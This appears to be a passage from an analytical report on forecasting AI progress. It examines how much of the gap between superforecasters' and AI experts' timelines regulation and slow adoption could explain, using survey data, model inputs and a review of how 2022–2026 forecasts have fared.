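Superforecasters gave many of the same reasons, but they most often cited the historical growth rate, which was not a leading reason for any other group. On productivity, superforecasters and AI industry staff were more likely than economists or policy researchers to expect diminishing returns from AI.

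Relying on past growth is different from expecting unusually strict regulation. A superforecaster may expect US growth to stay near 2% or 3% because it did so through several major inventions, without deciding what would hold it down this time. Past growth rates already include the effects of ordinary amounts of regulation and slow adoption, so this forecast makes some allowance for both. Readers can't tell how large that allowance is from a list of the forecaster's reasons.

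Respondents also disagreed about AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, some people whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs whose benefits would far outweigh any demographic or political obstacles. Two people could expect the same obstacles and still disagree about growth because only one expected these breakthroughs.

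### Disagreement within each group

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in forecasts came from disagreement about AI progress and how much from disagreement about its effects. They were testing Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they expect different capabilities.

They illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters. The slow and moderate scenarios count as one.

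| | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

A expects average growth of 4.4% (40% of 8 plus 60% of 2), and B expects about 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress and changed nothing else, B's average would rise to 3.8%, so most of their disagreement is about how likely rapid progress is.

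For the full calculation, let Y be growth, R the scenario and I a forecaster chosen at random. The variance of Y is then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

The first term is each forecaster's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario. The second is disagreement between forecasters about growth in the same scenario. The third is the spread caused by not knowing which scenario will happen, and it divides into each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario and disagreement between forecasters about how likely each scenario is.

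The table compares the example with the real forecasts of growth for 2025–2029.

| Share of variance | Example | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 83.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
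| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the example, disagreement about which scenario will occur matters more than disagreement about growth within a scenario. Among real economists, disagreement about growth within a scenario contributed about 50 times as much as disagreement about the scenario. The pattern was the same among superforecasters and AI experts, and in forecasts of employment. In every group, most of the spread in growth forecasts came from each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between forecasters.

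The economists disagreed about AI progress, despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. Their disagreement hardly affected their growth forecasts because they expected similar growth in every scenario. They forecast 2.5% growth under their own expectations for AI and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. In the example, by contrast, rapid progress makes growth at least 2.5 times as fast, so disagreement about its probability matters a great deal. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy, but few of them seem to have been in the sample.

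The decomposition has other weaknesses:

- Respondents may have imagined different AI systems under the same label. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics, which Karger and colleagues thought too consistent to explain much of the result.
- Because the slow and moderate scenarios count as one, disagreement about which of those two will happen appears as disagreement about growth. The effect is probably small for economists, whose median forecasts for 2025–2029 in the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 of a point.
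- The calculation leaves out forecasts that implied impossible distributions, including 22% of AI experts' and 17% of superforecasters' growth forecasts for 2025–2029.

The decomposition compares people within one group, so it doesn't explain why the median superforecaster differs from the median AI expert. It also doesn't apply to capability milestones, because a forecast of when AI will pass a test depends on AI progress, not on what the economy does afterwards.

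### Forecasts about policy

The survey also asked how likely six policies were to be adopted in the US by the end of 2026, which gives some evidence of how active superforecasters expect governments to be. Superforecasters gave each policy a lower chance than the other groups did. For example, they gave a retraining programme a 3.5% chance, compared with 10% from economists and 11% from AI experts.

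One of the six was a tax on organisations that use very large amounts of electricity for AI, which could slow both development and use. Another was a federal programme to speed up AI with about $120 billion a year in spending and faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. Superforecasters gave that programme a 5% chance, and AI experts gave it 20%. Superforecasters seem to doubt that governments will act quickly in either direction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they expect unusually heavy regulation. But the deadline was too close for the answers to be much evidence of what they expect in the 2030s.

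Superforecasters also expected the programme to add less to annual growth by 2030, with a median forecast of 0.1 percentage points compared with 0.5 for AI experts. If superforecasters had considered slow permits a major obstacle, they might have expected more from removing it. But the programme also included government grants and a new sales tax, so they may have doubted that the money would be well spent.

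*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an older FRI study, examined which future events would change people's minds about extinction risk from AI rather than about timelines. In it, 21 experts and three superforecasters suggested events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of them, along with popular questions from forecasting websites.

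The ratings measured how much a forecaster expected to learn from a question's answer, as a percentage of the most they could learn. Among superforecasters, a question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and governments would respond ineffectively.

Experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had aligned AI, meaning made it reliably pursue the goals they intended. One of their most informative questions was whether AI systems would, by 2030, deprive many people in a country of basic freedoms, such as access to their money or the right to vote. Questions about society, politics and economics made up 24% of the set from the interviews and 33% of the set from forecasting websites. Neither group seems to have been waiting mainly to learn about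 limits on AI development.

This is weak evidence about timelines. The rating combines how likely an event is with how much it would change a forecast, so a restriction could score low because superforecasters thought it unlikely. A ten-year halt could also move someone's date for advanced AI from 2050 to 2060 while barely changing their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues warned that their samples were small, and that all the experts were worried about AI while the superforecasters were sceptical. The differences between the two groups may reflect how dangerous they thought AI was rather than how they made forecasts. The study also ended in 2023, before most of the events that have since shaped AI policy.

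### Testing brakes on development

The economic survey can't show whether laws, shortages or protests delay AI capability itself. Respondents who forecast growth under the rapid scenario must assume that none of these stopped developers from building that AI by 2030. Superforecasters might think such delays very likely, but their growth forecasts for that scenario would not reflect this.

Researchers could measure the effect of new government limits on AI development by asking both groups when they expect the same capability milestone, and when they would expect it if governments imposed no new limits. If superforecasters answered 2060 and 2048 while experts answered 2046 and 2044, the gap would shrink from 14 years to four without new limits, so the limits would explain ten years of it. If superforecasters instead answered 2060 and 2058, the gap would stay at 14 years, and the limits would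 explain none of it.

Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2026 economic survey collected both dates, and LEAP's published AGI forecasts give only the date panelists expect. LEAP's question about what might block AGI by 2040 comes closest, but an answer that names regulation as an obstacle doesn't show how many years of delay the forecaster attributes to it.

The wording of such a question would matter. A forecaster told only that governments have imposed no limits by 2045 may conclude that AI was weak and nobody saw a need for rules. They might then give a later date, even if they believe that regulation slows AI down. Researchers could avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that an international agreement signed today prevented any new limits, however capable AI became.

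## Calculating how much of the gap brakes could explain

Without forecasts that assume no new limits on AI, the best alternative is to work backwards from the dates the two groups gave in 2022, which were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The calculation below estimates how likely superforecasters must have thought brakes were, if brakes were the only reason for their later date. FRI published the dates, but the calculation is this report's own and is only illustrative.

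### The delay superforecasters would have to expect

Counted from 2022, the experts' median for advanced AI was 24 years, and their 90% interval ran from 7 to 75 years. A lognormal distribution fits these figures well. It is a bell curve drawn on a scale where each step multiplies the waiting time instead of adding to it, so very late dates get more room than very early ones. The interval determines its spread, sigma:

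σ = ln(75 ÷ 7) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.72

The 1.645 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to its 95% point. The chance that advanced AI arrives within t years is then

F(t) = Φ(ln(t ÷ 24) ÷ 0.72)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted curve gives a 90% interval of 2029 to 2101, against the experts' own 2029 to 2097, and a 74% chance of advanced AI by 2060.

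Now assume that superforecasters accept this curve and add a brake that the experts left out. For their median to be 2060, the brake has to bring the 74% down to 50%. A permanent block with probability p does this when (1 − p) × 0.74 = 0.5, which makes p about 32%. A delay of d years with probability q does it when

(1 − q) × F(38) + q × F(38 − d) = 0.5

With a 20-year delay, F(18) is 34%, and q comes to about 61%.

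| Brake | Probability needed to move the median to 2060 |
|---|---|
| 10-year delay | Impossible (a certain delay gives 2056) |
| 14-year delay | 100% |
| 15-year delay | 91% |
| 20-year delay | 61% |
| 30-year delay | 35% |
| Permanent block | 32% |

These numbers are large, and they measure only how much the two groups disagree. If experts had already allowed for some regulation in their 2046 forecast, superforecasters would have to expect this much more. The brakes would also have to slow the development of AI, not just its use.

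People who thought a 20-year delay more likely than not would surely have made it one of their main arguments, but the published reasons include only one entry on deliberate slowdown. That makes it hard to believe that brakes alone explain the gap, although several smaller brakes could add up to a long delay without any one of them getting much attention.

Much weaker brakes would be enough if they explained only half the gap. If superforecasters' median based on technical progress alone were 2053, halfway between the two groups, a 29% chance of a 20-year delay would move their median to 2060, as would an 18% chance of a permanent block.

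### Whether the rest of the forecast fits

Any brake of 14 years or more in the table can produce the superforecasters' median. These brakes affect early and late dates differently, so the superforecasters' 90% interval, which Hadshar also reports, could help distinguish between them.

| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters' answer** | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| 32% chance of a permanent block | 2030 | 2060 | Never |
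| Certain 14-year delay | 2043 | 2060 | 2115 |
| 61% chance of a 20-year delay | 2033 | 2060 | 2115 |
| Technical progress at 63% of the experts' speed | 2034 | 2060 | 2146 |
| Slower technical progress, narrower spread | 2036 | 2060 | 2126 |

The permanent block doesn't fit the superforecasters' answers. If there is a 32% chance that advanced AI never arrives, there is no year by which it is 95% likely to have arrived, yet the median superforecaster named 2120. Participants could have answered "never", and one team in the tournament reported that its highest forecast was "never" because its author saw more than a 5% chance of human extinction first.

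The question about Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists gives the same result. A given chance of a permanent block would lower the probability by the same proportion at every date. Turning the experts' 45.5% for 2050 into the superforecasters' 20.5% would require a 55% chance of a block, but turning 85% into 74.8% for 2100 would require only 12%. Whatever made the superforecasters' 2050 forecast lower than the experts', they expected most of its effect to wear off by 2100.

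A 20-year delay matches the superforecasters' forecasts much better. With a 61% chance of such a delay, the experts' probability for 2050 becomes a weighted average of their actual 2050 figure and their 2030 figure, which was 3%. The result is 20%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. For 2100, the result is about 80%, slightly above theirs. This fit is about as good as one could expect, given that at most 15 experts answered the question.

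Unfortunately, this calculation can't show what causes the delay. A 61% chance that AI needs a breakthrough that takes 20 years to find gives exactly the same dates as a 61% chance of a 20-year legal limit on training runs. Steadily slower progress could also explain the gap. If superforecasters thought the technology would advance at 63% of the speed the experts expected, their upper limit would be later than the one reported, but a lognormal with a median of 38 years and a slightly smaller sigma of 0.61 gives 2036 to 2126, which is about as close to the reported interval as the 20-year delay.

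Separate evidence indicates that superforecasters did expect slower technical progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they gave lower probabilities than AI specialists did to the results AI later achieved on mathematics and language benchmarks. Regulation could hardly have affected those tests.

### AGI compared with explosive growth

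We can learn a little more from comparing milestones than from comparing dates. If deployment brakes explain part of the gap, the groups should differ more on economic growth than on AGI, because growth requires people to use the technology. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and experts as a whole gave it 25%. For growth above 15% in a year, the figures were 3.8% and 16%.

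Odds make such small probabilities easier to compare. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 25% means odds of 0.33 and 13% means odds of 0.15. The experts' odds were about 2.2 times the superforecasters' for AGI and about 4.8 times for explosive growth. The brake explanation predicts that the ratio would be larger for explosive growth.

Timing could explain a small part of the larger ratio. Growth takes a while to follow AGI, so a later AGI date leaves less time for it before 2070. If each group's AGI dates have the same spread as before (sigma of 0.72) and growth always follows AGI by ten years, experts should give explosive growth a 16% chance, which matches their forecast. Superforecasters should give it about 7%, so timing would raise the ratio only from 2.2 to 2.4. Lowering the superforecasters' figure to 3.8% would require a lag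 of about 18 years.

An extra eight years between AGI and explosive growth could reasonably represent heavier regulation and slower adoption, but the numbers could have other explanations. A superforecaster who expected a ten-year lag, but saw only an even chance that AGI could ever make the world economy grow by 15% in a year, would give nearly the same answer as one who expected the extra eight years. Shortages of land, energy or raw materials might limit growth even if every government welcomed AI and every firm adopted it at once.

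The result also depends on which experts and which wording one uses:

| Ratio of experts' odds to superforecasters' | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Explosive growth by 2070, called "transformative AI" | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Explosive growth by 2100, without the label | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The gap between AI specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts was much larger for growth than for AGI when the question mentioned transformative AI, but no larger when it didn't. If regulation, slow adoption and public resistance had caused this difference, it should have remained when the question didn't mention transformative AI, and among all experts it partly did.

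### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Another approach is to leave out forecasters' arrival dates and use only their forecasts of the things AI progress depends on. Forecasters in the tournament predicted computing prices, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms. FRI put these forecasts into Cotra's biological anchors model, which uses biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs.

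The model starts with a probability distribution for the amount of computation that training would take with 2020 methods. Better algorithms reduce the requirement every year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase what a developer can buy. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that the largest budget can cover by then. Hadshar lists the inputs, where FLOP stands for a single arithmetic operation:

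| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ (2024) |
| Years for computing prices to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for that spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, although their figure comes from a question about image recognition, where progress is easier than on something as broad as transformative AI. They expected far less spending. At the rate they forecast, the largest training run would cost around $130 million in 2040, whereas Cotra thought a developer might spend $100 billion by then, nearly 800 times as much.

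Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Hadshar gives the resulting median as about 2080 in one article and about 2090 in the other, and compares it with Cotra's 2040. The later date seems closer, since the model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and linear interpolation puts 50% at 2088. The comparison with 2040 is also a little unfair, because 2040 was Cotra's overall personal estimate from 2022. With Cotra's inputs, the model passes 50% sometime after 2050. The different inputs therefore account for a shift of 30 years or more, and spending growth is the largest reason.

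That comparison is with Cotra, not the tournament's experts. The experts' inputs tended to be about a factor of ten closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the model produced similar results from both groups' inputs. The exception was the most aggressive inputs, meaning the cheapest chips, highest spending and fastest algorithmic progress that each group considered plausible. With those, the model gave a 51% chance by 2050 for experts and 32% for superforecasters.

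If Cotra's model were right, the groups' typical views about chips, money and algorithms would explain little of the 14-year gap between their timelines. Something else, possibly brakes, would have to explain the rest.

### The same forecasts in Epoch's model

Epoch's Direct Approach leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. It works much like Cotra's model but replaces the biological comparisons with scaling laws. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, reports what happened when FRI replaced Epoch's default inputs with each group's forecasts:

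| | Epoch's defaults | All experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 6.4% to 11% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| **Outputs** | | | |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
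| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

The calculation puts the two groups 13 years apart, compared with 14 years between their actual dates. None of its inputs is explicitly about regulation, adoption or public opinion, so taken at face value, brakes would explain about one year of the gap.

The models probably give different results because they use the forecasts differently. FRI's main run of Cotra's model used each group's median for each input, whereas Epoch's model takes a range for spending growth and algorithmic progress. Experts and superforecasters differed most at the optimistic end of the spending range. That end makes the experts' median date earlier in Epoch's model, but only the most aggressive run of Cotra's model includes it.

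The 13 years aren't confirmation, because Epoch's milestone is human-level performance on a transformative task, which differs from the tournament's four-part test. FRI also thinks participants would probably have rejected both models. Asked directly in the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave explosive growth by 2070 less than a 4% chance, while the Direct Approach with their own inputs gives transformative AI a 53% chance by then. For experts, the figures were 16% and 65%.

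Brakes could explain much of those differences. The experts' odds fall by a factor of about 10 from the model's output to the survey answer, and the superforecasters' by a factor of nearly 30. Superforecasters may have expected more to go wrong between a powerful AI system and an economic boom, or they may just have had less faith in a model that extends scaling laws for decades. There's no way to tell which from these numbers.

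### Whether the spending forecasts already contain brakes

A low forecast of spending could reflect expected regulation or slow adoption as well as a judgment about business. Someone who thinks governments will limit the size of training runs should predict smaller training budgets. So should someone who expects hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly, because developers will have less revenue to spend. The models would then treat these brakes as ordinary economic inputs, and the 13 years would include some of their effect, even though the figure seems to leave it out.

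The teams' written reasons give this idea little support. The teams expected low spending because technology companies were cutting costs, a shortage of text would keep language models small, and better algorithms would make large budgets unnecessary. One team thought that researchers had been spending money partly to show off and that companies would soon stop them. The same team noted that running a single experiment for more than a few months is unwise, which limits how much it can cost.

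For computing prices, the teams did mention political trouble, mainly a war over Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made. But such a war wouldn't be a response to AI. Some participants could also imagine governments raising spending, through a national or international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a race between the United States and China.

The forecast ranges are more informative, and they suggest that superforecasters doubted a boom was possible rather than worried that someone would stop it. A forecaster who sees a serious chance of legal limits should have an especially low pessimistic forecast. Yet the superforecasters' pessimistic forecast for spending growth was 6.4% a year, slightly higher than the experts' 5.7%. The groups differed more in their optimistic forecasts, which were nearly 20% a year for experts and only 11% for superforecasters.

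Superforecasters also forecast lower spending than experts for 2024, only two years ahead, which left little time for new laws to take effect. Brakes may still have influenced the forecasts for 2050, and one team mentioned possible legislation on the related question about computing power. But most of the difference in spending forecasts probably reflects views about money and technology.

### One forecast split into ten factors

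Very few forecasters have published a separate number for regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Unusually for this debate, Sanders has both worked at OpenAI as a research engineer and won about $4,200 in the 2022 tournament.

Their milestone requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that people have deployed at scale. They list ten things that have to go right by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

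Because the factors multiply, logarithms are a fair way to divide the total reduction from 100% to 0.4% among them. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its probability divided by the logarithm of the final probability, so regulation's share is ln(0.70) ÷ ln(0.004), or about 6%. The probabilities below are Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, and the shares are this report's own calculation.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Share of the reduction |
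|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 9% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 17% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 33% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 9% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 14% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 6% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 2% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 6% |
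| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 2% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 1% |

All five derailments together account for about 18%. The first two, which account for 8%, are the only ones close to the four kinds of brake. The delay caused by AI is one of them because it includes the possibility that a very intelligent but expensive system advises people to slow down. If there were no chance of any derailment, the final probability would be only 1.1%. If instead running costs were certain to fall far enough, it would be 2.5%.

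These are shares of a single forecast, but the contest also allows a rough estimate of how much of a disagreement derailments could explain. Its judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Even if the judges saw no risk of derailment, regulation could explain only part of the gap between their forecasts and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. Depending on the judge, it could account for at most 8% to 11% of the gap on the log scale, and all the derailments together for at most 21% to 30%.

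One objection is that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a tiny result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection and answer that each estimate already assumes success at the earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. If the technical estimates are still too low, correcting them would shrink the total reduction and increase regulation's share of it.

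The early deadline lowers regulation's share for the same reason. By 2100, engineers would have had far longer to make AI cheap and robots capable. If each of the five technical steps had a 90% chance by then and the risks of derailment stayed the same, regulation's share would rise from 6% to 24%, and that of all derailments from 18% to 65%. Many derailments would only delay AI, so they should be less likely to prevent it until 2100 than until 2043. Still, the 6% was calculated for 2043 and can't simply be applied to forecasts of 2046 and 2060.

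Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk of regulation to rise steeply once AGI exists, as people fear for their jobs and governments worry about national security. Such regulation would come too late to delay the tournament's milestone. It is a much better explanation for low forecasts of explosive growth.

### A range for the 14 years

The forecast dates alone are consistent with brakes explaining none of the gap, all of it, or anything in between. Narrowing that range requires a measure of how much superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about brakes, and the best available measures come from other people in other years.

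The largest difference is from the 2023 debate about AI risk, where the sceptics and the worried group were 16 percentage points apart on whether powerful AI would go largely undeployed. Treating that whole difference as a permanent block on development would move the experts' median from 2046 to about 2051. This is generous to brakes as an explanation, because the question was about deployment. Treating the difference as a 20-year delay would move the median to about 2050. At the other extreme, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave the same date for the first government restriction on releasing an AI system, which suggests no difference.

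Brakes therefore plausibly explain between zero and five years of the 14-year gap, up to about a third. This range is a judgment based on thin evidence, not a confidence interval. The figure could be higher if superforecasters in 2022 were much more worried about limits on development than either later group. Brakes would explain seven or eight years if those superforecasters saw a 30% chance of a 20-year delay and experts saw none. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the same 30% probability to derailment by regulation, but no published forecast shows a disagreement that large about development.

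The range applies only to the tournament's date for advanced AI. It can't be used for the 2026 panel because superforecasters there gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did, so there was no delay to explain. Brakes probably matter more for explosive growth, but there is no defensible figure for their effect on it because nobody asked forecasters how fast the economy could grow without those brakes.

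## How the forecasts have fared so far

The deadlines for some of the forecasts from 2022 and 2025 have now passed. Regulation and slow adoption can hardly affect AI's test scores, so if superforecasters expected lower scores than AI specialists did, they were almost certainly expecting slower technical progress. Forecasts about laws, driverless taxis and AI at work are a better test of whether regulation, slow adoption and public resistance have slowed AI as much as people expected.

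### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

Four questions in the 2022 tournament were about AI's performance on tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading long passages. The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result:

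| | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

AI did better than either group expected, but it surprised superforecasters more. This favours the specialists' view of AI progress, though perhaps not by much more than a single ratio of three or four to one. Multiplying the ratios from all four results would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the results to be independent, and the same advances in language models drove all four.

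The Olympiad forecasts also allow a rough comparison with the 2046 and 2060 dates for advanced AI. Suppose both groups' forecasts for the gold medal had the same lognormal spread as the experts' forecast for advanced AI (sigma of 0.72). If the chance of a medal within three years is p, the median wait is

3 × exp(0.72 × z)

where z is the number of standard deviations below the middle of a bell curve at which a share p remains. The specialists' 8.6% gives a median wait of about 8 years, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives about 12.6 years, or 1.57 times as long. Multiplying the experts' 24-year wait for advanced AI by 1.57 gives 38 years, which is 2060, the date superforecasters actually gave.

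On these numbers, slower technical progress would explain the whole gap without any effect from regulation, slow adoption or public resistance. The match is this close partly by luck. If superforecasters had given the medal a 4% chance, the same method would put their date for advanced AI at 2054 and leave six years unexplained. Even so, superforecasters were clearly more cautious than specialists about a contest that no government was likely to interfere with.

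The specialists' advantage disappears when all 38 questions with known answers are counted. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Superforecasters narrowed the gap with more accurate forecasts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

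Superforecasters therefore expected less change than specialists in both subjects. Their forecasts were less accurate than the specialists' for AI, which improved quickly, and more accurate for climate technology, which didn't. A general tendency to expect slow change would explain both results, even if superforecasters had no special view about AI regulation. But hydrogen plants and carbon capture need permits, subsidies and customers, so this tendency may include some allowance for regulation and slow adoption.

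Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

### Other comparisons of generalists and experts

Forecasters had underestimated AI on similar tests before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting company, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported the first results. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. They overestimated only how well image classifiers would withstand deliberately misleading images.

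A year later, in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU, including those of the 2022 tournament's participants. Metaculus forecasters did best, followed closely by Steinhardt, then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and last, Hypermind's forecasters. The superforecasters had probably underestimated progress in all areas. Many Metaculus users are generalists, so professional knowledge of AI wasn't necessary for a good forecast.

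Todd, who is a member of LEAP's panel, made a broader comparison in October 2026. It covers money and adoption as well as test scores:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
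| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the panel, but he was still far too cautious. He found that AI company leaders, unlike superforecasters, experts and the public, had been slightly too optimistic. When these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

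This is an informal comparison, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. Both groups also made some of the same errors. The median expert and the median superforecaster in LEAP each expected AI to score about 75% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030, and AI passed both forecasts more than four years early.

Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two misjudgments about AI progress, neither of which involved regulation, slow adoption or public resistance. In early 2025 he was unsure whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate it had reached in 2024, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how much benchmark scores would rise. On a steady trend, a score is as likely to double from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, but he had expected something more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Superforecasters who made the same mistakes would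 have given later dates even if they expected no regulation.

By mid-2026, two of the leading developers were already earning more than superforecasters had expected them to earn by the end of the year. If slow adoption has limited these developers' revenue, and therefore their training budgets, it has done so less than the superforecasters' forecasts implied.

However, most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic output or employment, even though AI use and sales are higher than they expected. Someone who expected slow adoption would have predicted this small effect, but someone who expected a very fast takeoff a few years later might have too, so it doesn't yet favour either view.

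### US regulation at the end of 2026

Participants in a 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, expected little meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027. With less than a month to go, they have been right about legislation. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and that none was law as of 4 December.

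The forecast is harder to score if policy includes presidential actions. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about very large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models lasted less than three weeks. Someone could reasonably call these interventions meaningful, but neither put a lasting limit on what companies could build or sell.

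The states have done more than Congress. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Such rules add work for companies but don't limit how capable their models can become.

All three federal proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking releases would mainly slow deployment. One proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would slow development. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

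A forecaster who expected US law to slow AI development by 2026 would have been wrong. Superforecasters may not have made that mistake. Their median date was 2060, so they could have expected strict laws in the 2030s, after AI had frightened more people. The three proposals make such laws a little easier to imagine than they were in 2022.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest recent case of a government restricting AI that people were already using. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had entered a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to operate on city streets, where they were giving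 more than half a million rides a week.

Regulators imposed the ban because the cars had made mistakes, so a forecaster who had expected slow growth because of regulation and one who had expected it because the technology wasn't ready could both cite it as evidence. Waymo also chose to stop freeway rides in places where California's regulators had no authority.

Ride counts give a rough idea of whose robotaxi forecasts are doing better. In late 2024, when driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week. Half a million rides a week is 3.3 times as many, which would be about 0.9% of trips if the total number of trips hadn't changed. Other companies' driverless taxis would raise that share, and growth in ordinary ride-hailing would lower it.

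The share would have to grow about eightfold in a year to reach the median expert's forecast of 7% in 2027. It would have to slightly more than double, as it has almost every year, to reach the superforecasters' 2%. This is the only adoption forecast so far on which the superforecasters' greater caution looks likely to make them more accurate. They may have given more weight here to regulation and the physical difficulty of expanding.

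Caution about robotaxis wouldn't have helped anyone forecast advanced AI, because a freeway ban has no obvious effect on whether a model can pass a Turing test or solve programming problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the two-year rule
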